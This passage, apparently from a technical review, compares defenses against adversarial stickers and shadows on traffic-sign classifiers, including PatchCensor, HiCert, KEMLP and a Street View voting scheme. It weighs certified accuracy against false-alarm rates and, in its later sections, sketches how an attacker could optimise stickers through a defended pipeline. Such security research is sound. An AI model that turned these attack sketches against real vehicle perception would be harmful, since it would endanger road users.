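Huang and colleagues had found the same problem with a photograph of a mud turtle. The clean image got 69 votes for "mud turtle" and 53 for "terrapin", a similar animal, and a patch turned all 122 into "terrapin". They argued, correctly, that the attacker doesn't control the network's mistake under the mask and that developers can use clean images to estimate how often such mistakes occur. But with a 2% patch, about 30% of German signs still have no guarantee. Because the car receives only unanimous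 labels, it can't tell a sign attacked this way from a clean 100 sign.

Zhou and colleagues' method, HiCert, also uses the network's confidence, which is the probability the network assigns to its chosen label. The developer sets a confidence threshold τ. HiCert raises an alarm if the network labels any masked copy differently from the whole image, or gives any copy the same label with confidence below τ. It certifies a clean sign if the network's confidence is below τ for every masked copy it mislabels.

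Suppose τ is 0.8, and the masked copies of the 50 sign that get the label "100" all have a confidence of 0.6 or less. The attacker puts the patch under the mask in one of these copies and makes every other copy read "100". The mask hides the patch, so the patch can't raise that copy's confidence above 0.6, and the alarm goes off. If the attacker instead puts the patch under a mask that gives "50", the labels disagree and the alarm also goes off.

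A masked copy classified as "100" with a confidence of 0.95 would still prevent certification. HiCert couldn't certify an ImageNet photograph of a combination lock, which was classified as a "padlock" with a confidence of 0.95 when a mask hid its dial. A mask over the first digit of a speed limit could cause a similarly confident mistake.

HiCert can also certify signs that the network misclassifies before any attack. For these signs, it guarantees an alarm for the clean sign and for every patched version that the network still misclassifies.

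### What the extra certificates cost

HiCert can certify a clean sign and still raise an alarm on it. With τ = 1, it would do both for every sign. Certified accuracy therefore has to be read together with the false-alarm rate, the share of correctly classified clean signs that set off the alarm.

The table gives both for GTSRB with the masked autoencoder and a 2% patch. Zhou and colleagues report false-alarm rates only for ImageNet, but the rates for signs follow from their results for PatchGuard++, an older method, because at the same threshold PatchGuard++ certifies exactly the correctly classified signs on which HiCert raises no alarm.

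| Alarm rule | Certified accuracy | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement only, as in PatchCensor | 74.3% | 23.8% |
| HiCert, τ = 0.5 | 80.7% | 29.2% |
| HiCert, τ = 0.6 | 84.2% | 32.9% |
| HiCert, τ = 0.7 | 87.7% | 37.4% |
| HiCert, τ = 0.8 | 91.7% | 44.5% |
| HiCert, τ = 0.9 | 96.6% | 59.1% |

Up to τ = 0.7, each extra point of certified accuracy comes with about one more point of false alarms. False alarms then rise faster, and raising τ from 0.8 to 0.9 adds about 5 points of certified accuracy but nearly 15 points of false alarms. Zhou and colleagues recommend a high threshold such as 0.8 where safety matters most, but a car that rejected almost half of the signs it read correctly would be of little use.

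They also ran an attack on 500 signs, with 80 random starts of 150 steps each and patches covering 2%, 8% or 18% of the image. Depending on the patch size, PatchCensor's rule failed to flag a wrong label on 6.8% to 18.8% of signs. HiCert missed fewer attacks. This is evidence that the gap in PatchCensor's guarantee matters in practice. The attack probably understates the gap, because its gradients came from the undefended network and it did not deliberately place patches under masks that already gave a wrong label.

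Defending against stickers in several pieces would raise the false-alarm rate further. On ImageNet with τ = 0.8, HiCert's false-alarm rate was 47.1% when it defended against one square covering 1% of the image, and 61.2% when it defended against two squares with the same total area.

### Dirt, shadows and leaves

Even PatchCensor's false-alarm rate, 28.8% of clean signs, is too high for a driver to take each alarm seriously. If one sign in 10,000 carried an adversarial patch and the alarm caught all of them, there would be about 2,880 false alarms for every real one. The rate is also too high for an automatic response, since a car that slowed down at more than a quarter of all signs could create new dangers.

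Ordinary obstructions probably make this worse. Huang and colleagues note that their guarantee also covers natural patches. A leaf or a splash of mud that fits in the certified square can't do more harm than the worst possible sticker, so a certified sign still gets either the correct label or an alarm. But the guarantee doesn't limit the number of alarms. If PatchCensor masks a sign that already has a leaf on it, two areas are hidden, and the model may fail to recognize a sign it could read under any single mask. PatchCleanser's stricter condition covers this case, so training on pairs of masks might reduce these alarms.

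A shadow across half of a sign is too large for the certificate to cover. It could also lower the network's confidence in every masked copy, which might set off HiCert's alarm even if all the labels are correct.

If dirt on a sign makes the network read an 80 as a 30, the car should get an alarm. If the network still reads the sign correctly, the alarm is as harmful as any other false alarm. A useful test would separately count justified alarms, false alarms, and wrong labels that raise no alarm.

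Neither PatchCensor nor HiCert includes such a test. Their alarm rates come from unmodified GTSRB photographs, which vary in lighting and image quality, so shadows or dirt may already cause some of the alarms, but neither paper breaks the alarms down by cause. The code for both methods is public, so someone could rerun them on the same test images with leaves, mud and shadows added.

Zhou and colleagues suggest taking several pictures in quick succession before deciding whether to act on an alarm. This could help when blur or a passing shadow causes the alarm. It would help much less when the alarm comes from a mask that hides the only digit distinguishing two speed limits, because the mask would hide that digit in every frame.

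## Checking shape and content against the predicted class

PatchCensor and HiCert compare the labels that a network gives to masked copies of the same image. A defense can also compare a label with known facts about road signs. Every stop sign is an octagon, for example, so a network that labels a red octagon "speed limit 50" has probably made a mistake. In 2021, Gürel and colleagues built the Knowledge Enhanced Machine Learning Pipeline (KEMLP), a classifier based on such facts. They reran DOA to get baselines for it.

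### Twelve signs and 18 detectors

KEMLP combines a main classifier, GTSRB-CNN, with 18 auxiliary networks that detect features of a sign. Gürel and colleagues covered only 12 of the 43 GTSRB classes, because each class needs its own rules and detectors, and building them for all 43 would have taken a lot of engineering work.

Six of the 12 signs have a border that no other sign in the set has: stop, priority road, yield, construction area, do not enter, and end of previous limitation. The other six share two borders. The speed limits of 20, 50 and 120 and "no vehicles" have a red ring, and "keep right" and "turn left ahead" are blue discs.

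| Networks | Number | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main classifier | 1 | Whole image | One of the 12 classes |
| Border detectors, feature implies class | 6 | Border pixels | Whether one of the six unique borders is present |
| Border detectors, class implies feature | 8 | Border pixels | Whether one of the eight borders is present |
| Content detectors | 3 | Contours of the content | Blank circle, arrow right and down, or arrow left |
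| Digit reader | 1 | Contours of the content | 20, 50 or 120 |

KEMLP first finds the sign with GrabCut, a 2004 algorithm that separates an object from its background. For the border detectors, it then deletes the background and the sign's content, along with any part of a sticker that lies inside the border. For the content detectors, it keeps the content instead and reduces it to contours with an edge filter.

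The detectors supply two kinds of rule. In a permissive rule, a feature implies a class. For example, if the border is an octagon, the sign is a stop sign. In a preventative rule, a class implies a feature, so if the sign is a stop sign, its border is an octagon. Each of the 12 signs has one rule of each kind. For the 50 speed limit sign, the digits "50" imply the class, and the class implies a red ring.

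KEMLP uses two separate octagon detectors because the two rules are sensitive to different mistakes. The permissive detector should almost never fire on another sign, even if it misses some stop signs. The preventative detector should almost never miss an octagon, even if it sometimes fires on other shapes. Gürel and colleagues trained each detector with a heavier penalty for the mistake it most needs to avoid.

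### Adding up the rules

Suppose the question is whether a sign is a stop sign. The answer o is 1 for yes and 0 for no, and KEMLP gives it the probability

$$P(o) \propto \exp\Big(b_o + w_* \mathbb{1}\{o = s_*\} + \sum_i w_i \mathbb{1}\{s_i \Rightarrow o\} + \sum_j w_j \mathbb{1}\{o \Rightarrow s_j\}\Big)$$

Here $s_*$ is the main classifier's answer, $s_i$ and $s_j$ are the outputs of the permissive and preventative detectors, the w's are weights, and $b_o$ accounts for some answers being more common than others. The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 when the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise. An "if" statement counts as true when its condition isn't met, so a yield sign with a triangular border doesn't violate the octagon rules.

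In this example, stickers on a stop sign make the main classifier output "50", but both octagon detectors still detect an octagon. The weights below are invented, and $b_o$ is zero.

| Rule | Weight | Points for "stop" | Points for "not stop" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree with the main classifier | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Octagon implies stop | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Stop implies octagon | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Total | | 4.5 | 3.5 |

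"Stop" leads by one point, which gives it a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or 73%. If the stickers also fool both octagon detectors, "stop" has 3 points against 6.5, and its probability drops to 3%.

If the main classifier outputs "stop" but neither detector finds an octagon, "stop" wins by 5 points to 4.5. This is correct for a stop sign with a damaged border but wrong for a speed limit sign that an attacker has disguised as a stop sign. The three outputs are the same in both cases, so the choice of weights determines which case the system gets right.

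Gürel and colleagues fit the weights by maximum likelihood, choosing the values that make the correct labels most probable. In their simplified theory, the best weight for a stop-sign detector is the natural logarithm of the ratio between how often it fires on stop signs and how often it fires on other signs, so a detector with a ratio of about 20 would get a weight of 3. But the main classifier is almost always right on clean images, so it would get nearly all the weight. To imitate attacks, they flipped its output at random in a chosen share of the training examples, called β.

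They tried eleven values of β from 0 to 1 and reported the best results. The best value was 0.4 for stickers, 0.8 for attacks computed on the main classifier's weights, and 0.2 for attacks computed on copies and for fog and similar conditions. A car would have to use one value for everything, so the best figures for different attacks don't describe a single system. The choice seems to matter little for clean signs, where accuracy was 98.28% at both 0.2 and 0.8. Gürel and colleagues also found consistent gains over the main classifiers with β fixed at 0.5.

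### A bound that assumes independent errors

Gürel and colleagues also prove that adding detectors improves accuracy under certain conditions. In the simplest case, there are n permissive and n preventative detectors for a yes-or-no question, and

$$A \geq 1 - \exp\big(-2n(a - e)^2\big)$$

A is the average of the accuracies on clean and attacked signs. The truth rate, a, is the probability that a permissive detector fires when its class is present, or that a preventative detector reports a missing feature when the class is absent. The false rate, e, is the probability that a detector gives the same output wrongly. On a real stop sign, the answer is correct if more permissive detectors fire for "stop" than preventative detectors report a missing stop-sign feature.

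With n = 4 and a − e = 0.5, the bound is 1 − exp(−2), or about 86%. That takes eight detectors, because n = 4 means four of each kind.

The proof seems to contain a slip. It applies a standard inequality with n independent votes, but there are 2n. Correcting this halves the exponent and lowers the guarantee for the same example to 1 − e⁻¹, or 63%. However, if a is 0.75 and e is 0.25, each of the eight detectors is right three times out of four, and a direct calculation gives 93% accuracy for the example, with ties decided by a coin toss.

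The bigger problem is that KEMLP has only one rule of each kind per sign, so n is 1. For a − e = 0.5, the published formula then guarantees only 39% accuracy and the corrected one 22%, both worse than guessing. Another theorem gives a condition under which KEMLP is guaranteed to be more accurate than its main classifier. If the main classifier is right on every clean sign and on 5% of stickered ones, meeting that condition takes at least five detectors of each kind, even if the detectors never make a mistake. The theory therefore can't explain the experimental results below.

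All of this also assumes that the detectors make their errors independently, given the true class and whether an attack is present. If the eight detectors in the example were always right or wrong together, their combined accuracy would be 75%, the same as a single detector's, instead of 93%.

KEMLP's detectors can fail together for several reasons. Both octagon detectors receive border pixels from the same GrabCut step, so if GrabCut cuts off a corner of the sign, they both get a damaged octagon. All the detectors except the digit reader have the same architecture as the main classifier. Bad weather can also affect every network at once, and the results are consistent with that. In simulated fog, KEMLP classified 78.14% of signs correctly, only about two points more than GTSRB-CNN alone. With altered contrast it gained almost 15 points, so the detectors can help a great deal when their errors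 differ from the main classifier's.

The simplified bound also assumes that a and e stay the same under attack. This may be reasonable if the attacker doesn't know about the detectors, but one who does has an incentive to make them fail at the same time as the main classifier.

### Reused stickers on 40 stop signs

For the sticker test, Gürel and colleagues took the RP2 stickers that Eykholt and his co-authors had made, kept the same colours and mask, and placed them digitally on the same 40 stop signs. They built KEMLP around seven versions of GTSRB-CNN. The table gives the percentage of stop signs classified correctly.

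| Main classifier | Clean, alone | Stickers, alone | Clean, with KEMLP | Stickers, with KEMLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal training | 100 | 5 | 100 | 87.5 |
| Whole-image adversarial training, cap 4 | 100 | 12.5 | 100 | 90 |
| Cap 8 | 97.5 | 37.5 | 100 | 90 |
| Cap 16 | 87.5 | 50 | 100 | 90 |
| Cap 32 | 62.5 | 32.5 | 100 | 90 |
| DOA, 5×5 | 95 | 90 | 100 | 100 |
| DOA, 7×7 | 57.5 | 32.5 | 100 | 100 |

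KEMLP raises the number of correctly classified signs from 2 to 35 with the normally trained classifier. With either DOA model, it classifies all 40 correctly, with and without stickers.

The quality of the main classifier hardly affects these results. The 7×7 DOA model misreads 27 of the 40 stickered signs, yet KEMLP corrects every one. "Stop" can get direct support only from the main classifier and the two octagon detectors, so the octagon detectors must have outweighed the main classifier on those 27 signs. They may have failed on about five other signs that the DOA models read correctly. That would explain why KEMLP falls short of 100% with the weaker main classifiers, although the paper doesn't report results for individual detectors.

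The test lacks an important comparison with an octagon detector alone, without the main classifier or the weighted vote. Such a detector might have done nearly as well, because an octagon identifies a stop sign almost uniquely. This makes stop signs the easiest case for a shape check.

The stickers were also unsuitable for testing KEMLP, because Eykholt and his co-authors had designed them to fool an undefended classifier. Nobody had optimised them against the octagon detectors, or against the DOA or adversarially trained networks, so even the standalone figures for those networks come from a transferred attack.

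A sticker on the border would be a more serious threat. Ji and colleagues designed a ring-shaped patch that follows the edge of a sign, where KEMLP's border detectors take their input. The patch was designed to fool ordinary classifiers and might leave the octagon recognisable. But an attacker could add the octagon detectors to the optimisation and search for a ring that fools all three networks.

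On the 3,888 clean test images of all 12 classes, KEMLP lowered the normal classifier's accuracy only slightly, from 99.38% to 98.28%, or from about 24 errors to about 67. When adversarial training had reduced the main classifier's clean accuracy, KEMLP recovered much of the loss. With a cap of 32, it raised clean accuracy from 74.74% to 91.46%.

### When only the digits differ

The border rules can't separate one speed limit from another. If a sticker makes the main classifier read a 30 sign as "80", the border check still passes because both signs have a red ring. A colour check doesn't help either, so the decision depends entirely on the content.

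KEMLP's digit reader is a neural network, and it gets its contours from the part of the sign where the sticker is. A sticker that looks like an extra stroke may therefore mislead the digit reader and the main classifier in the same way. Saxena and colleagues encountered the same dependence on small central symbols when they masked German signs. The 12 classes also leave out the hardest pairs, since they include speed limits of 20, 50 and 120 but not 30 or 80. Gürel and colleagues say they chose signs with diverse appearances, and they tested the stickers only on stop signs.

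Chen and Zhao (2025), in *Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Neural Probabilistic Circuits*, provide a way to measure this problem. Their classifier first predicts attributes such as colour, shape and symbol, and a separate model then computes the probability of each class from them. They prove a limit on how far an attack can shift the final probabilities, and it depends only on how far the attack shifts the attribute predictions. The second model makes the limit neither better nor worse. (They too assume that the attributes are independent once the image is given.)

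They then add some tolerance for mistakes. Let d be the smallest number of attributes in which any two classes differ. Their improved method groups each class with combinations of attributes that differ from it in at most

$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{d - 1}{2} \right\rfloor$$

places. If every two classes differ in at least three attributes, r is 1. A no-entry sign whose colour the network wrongly predicts as blue can then still count as a no-entry sign, because its shape and symbol are right.

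A 30 sign and an 80 sign have the same colour and shape and differ only in the number, so d is 1 and r is 0, which means the method can't tolerate even one wrong attribute. Giving every speed limit its own colour would raise d to 2, and the method could then detect one wrong attribute but not correct it. Chen and Zhao study attacks of limited size spread over the whole image, not patches, but this counting argument applies to any attack that can change one attribute.

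*CARE* (2022) uses the same 12 German signs as KEMLP and has 20 hand-designed detectors for their borders and contents. It combines the detectors' confidence scores with the main classifier's 12 class scores. More detectors can help if their errors differ, but more shape detectors still wouldn't distinguish between two speed limits.

Shape rules can also support an attack. Ma and colleagues made posters that detectors classify as stop signs, even though people mostly don't see them that way. If a poster shows a red octagon with a picture inside, KEMLP's rule that an octagon implies a stop sign would support the wrong classification. KEMLP has no rule requiring the word "STOP". A detector for such a rule would have to read the word, since text-like shapes were apparently enough to get past ContraNet.

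### Attacks on a copy of the whole pipeline

Gürel and colleagues couldn't run ordinary PGD through KEMLP because GrabCut and some other steps have no useful gradient, so they tried three substitute attacks. The first used the main classifier's weights and ignored the detectors. The second used a newly trained copy of the main classifier. For the third, they labelled the training images with the whole pipeline's output, trained a single GTSRB-CNN on those labels, and attacked this copy, hoping the changes would also fool KEMLP.

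The table gives accuracy in percent for KEMLP with the normally trained main classifier. The attacks are faint changes to the whole image, with caps from 4 to 32.

| Cap | Main classifier alone, attacked directly | KEMLP, main classifier attacked directly | KEMLP, copy of main classifier attacked | KEMLP, copy of pipeline attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 67.31 | 85.39 | 91.36 | 89.76 |
| 8 | 43.13 | 71.76 | 79.53 | 76.18 |
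| 16 | 13.50 | 48.89 | 61.21 | 56.07 |
| 32 | 3.63 | 26.13 | 41.85 | 37.50 |

KEMLP outperforms its main classifier under all these attacks. Gürel and colleagues conclude that its robustness isn't due only to gradient masking, since attacks computed on copies don't use KEMLP's gradients.

However, attacking through a copy of the pipeline was less effective than ignoring the detectors and attacking the main classifier directly, though the comparison isn't exact because the direct attack used a different β. The copy's training may explain why the copy was less effective. KEMLP and an ordinary classifier both label clean images correctly almost every time, so the pipeline's labels for the training images were probably almost the same as the original ones. A network trained on them would learn to classify signs but would get very few examples of a detector overruling the main classifier.

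The results support this explanation. At a cap of 8, attacking with the copy of the pipeline instead of the copy of the main classifier lowered the main classifier's accuracy by 7.5 points, from 67.98% to 60.52%, but KEMLP's by only 3.4. The pipeline copy therefore seems to produce a stronger attack on the main classifier without exploiting a weakness in the detectors. A better copy would also need training images on which the main classifier and the detectors disagree, such as stop signs with many different stickers.

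KEMLP's gains nearly disappear when the main classifier is already robust to the attack. When the main classifier was adversarially trained at a cap of 32, KEMLP scored 65.23% under the strongest attack on the pipeline copy, slightly below the main classifier's 66.08%. Gürel and colleagues also attacked the pipeline copy with simulated snow, fog, JPEG compression and other distortions. Under the stronger snow attack, the normal classifier scored 36.45% and KEMLP scored 52.16%. None of the attacks on a copy used stickers.

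A sticker attack on the full pipeline looks feasible. The attacker could run GrabCut at every step, treat the resulting mask as fixed, and compute gradients through the border detectors and the main classifier. This is a form of BPDA, the technique Chiang and colleagues used against digital watermarking. For a stop sign, the loss would reward a wrong label from the main classifier and a missing octagon from both detectors. The sticker would have to reach the border, since KEMLP deletes everything else before the octagon detectors run. The attacker could also try to make GrabCut fail, which would affect all the detectors at once.

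### Counting the shapes on a sign

*Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (2025) presents an attack on real signs and proposes a much simpler check against it. Ordinary signs have few shapes and edges, and the attack patterns add many. The check divides the image into separate shapes, counts them, and flags the sign if the count exceeds a threshold.

The researchers used 54 clean and 400 attacked photographs taken from fixed positions, and 476 clean and 1,158 attacked ones from a moving car. The attacked signs generally had more shapes, with limited overlap between the two groups. However, the researchers appear to have chosen the threshold using the same photographs, so testing it on new signs would be fairer.

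Counting shapes cannot show which label is correct, since 30 and 80 speed limit signs have about the same number. It also may not work for every sticker. The RP2 stickers would add several rectangles to a stop sign, but one plain square might add only one shape. An attacker who knew the threshold could also choose patterns with few separate parts. A genuine sign with many shapes might already be close to the limit.

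### Comparing a sign with its past

All these checks rely on what is generally true of a type of sign. A car could instead check what a particular sign looked like before. *Time Traveling to Defend Against Adversarial Example Attacks in Image Classification* (Etim, 2024) uses the car's location to retrieve three earlier photographs of the same sign from Google Street View. LISA-CNN classifies the current image and the three old ones, and the car accepts the majority label.

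The test used five American signs: stop, pedestrian crossing, yield, merge and turn right. The attack used a digitally added shadow, not a sticker. An optimiser searched for the position and shape of a dark polygon that would change the network's label for the sign. It succeeded on all five signs, and the network assigned the wrong labels between 77.57% and 93.51% confidence.

LISA-CNN classified all 15 old photographs correctly, including one from 2016, so the vote restored the correct label on all five signs. A version of LISA-CNN trained on shadows got only the stop and yield signs right. With just five signs, the Wilson interval for a perfect score includes true success rates as low as 57%.

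Testing more signs under attack wouldn't make the results much more informative, because three old images that agree always outvote the current one. Once LISA-CNN had classified the 15 old photographs correctly, the defense was certain to score 100%, whether the attack was a shadow, a sticker or a sheet of black paper. The defense depends on how often old photographs exist, show the right sign and are easy to read. Etim notes that the programming interface often returns low-resolution images, so some signs required manual screenshots.

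The same arithmetic makes the defense fail when a sign has really changed. If a town lowers a limit from 50 to 30, the three old photographs outweigh the new sign, and the car continues at 50. The error would last until enough new photographs were available. Newly installed signs have no earlier photographs, and neither do temporary signs at roadworks, where a correct speed limit is especially important.

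Etim acknowledges the problem of new and changed signs and suggests issuing a warning when the current label doesn't match the past ones. The car would no longer trust old photographs blindly, but it would get the same warning for a vandalised sign as for a replaced one. An attacker could also leave a sticker in place until the Street View car next passed, and after two visits the sticker would appear in a majority of the three old photographs. Etim excludes this attack from the threat model by assuming that the stored images are clean, and also assumes that the attacker can't falsify the car's GPS position.

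The old photographs may add little for a car that already has a map of speed limits. They would be most useful as a separate check on the map. If the map and the photographs both give 50 but the camera reads 80, a sticker is a plausible cause. If the camera reads 30, the car would be safer driving at 30 until it has better information, even though the sign may have been attacked.
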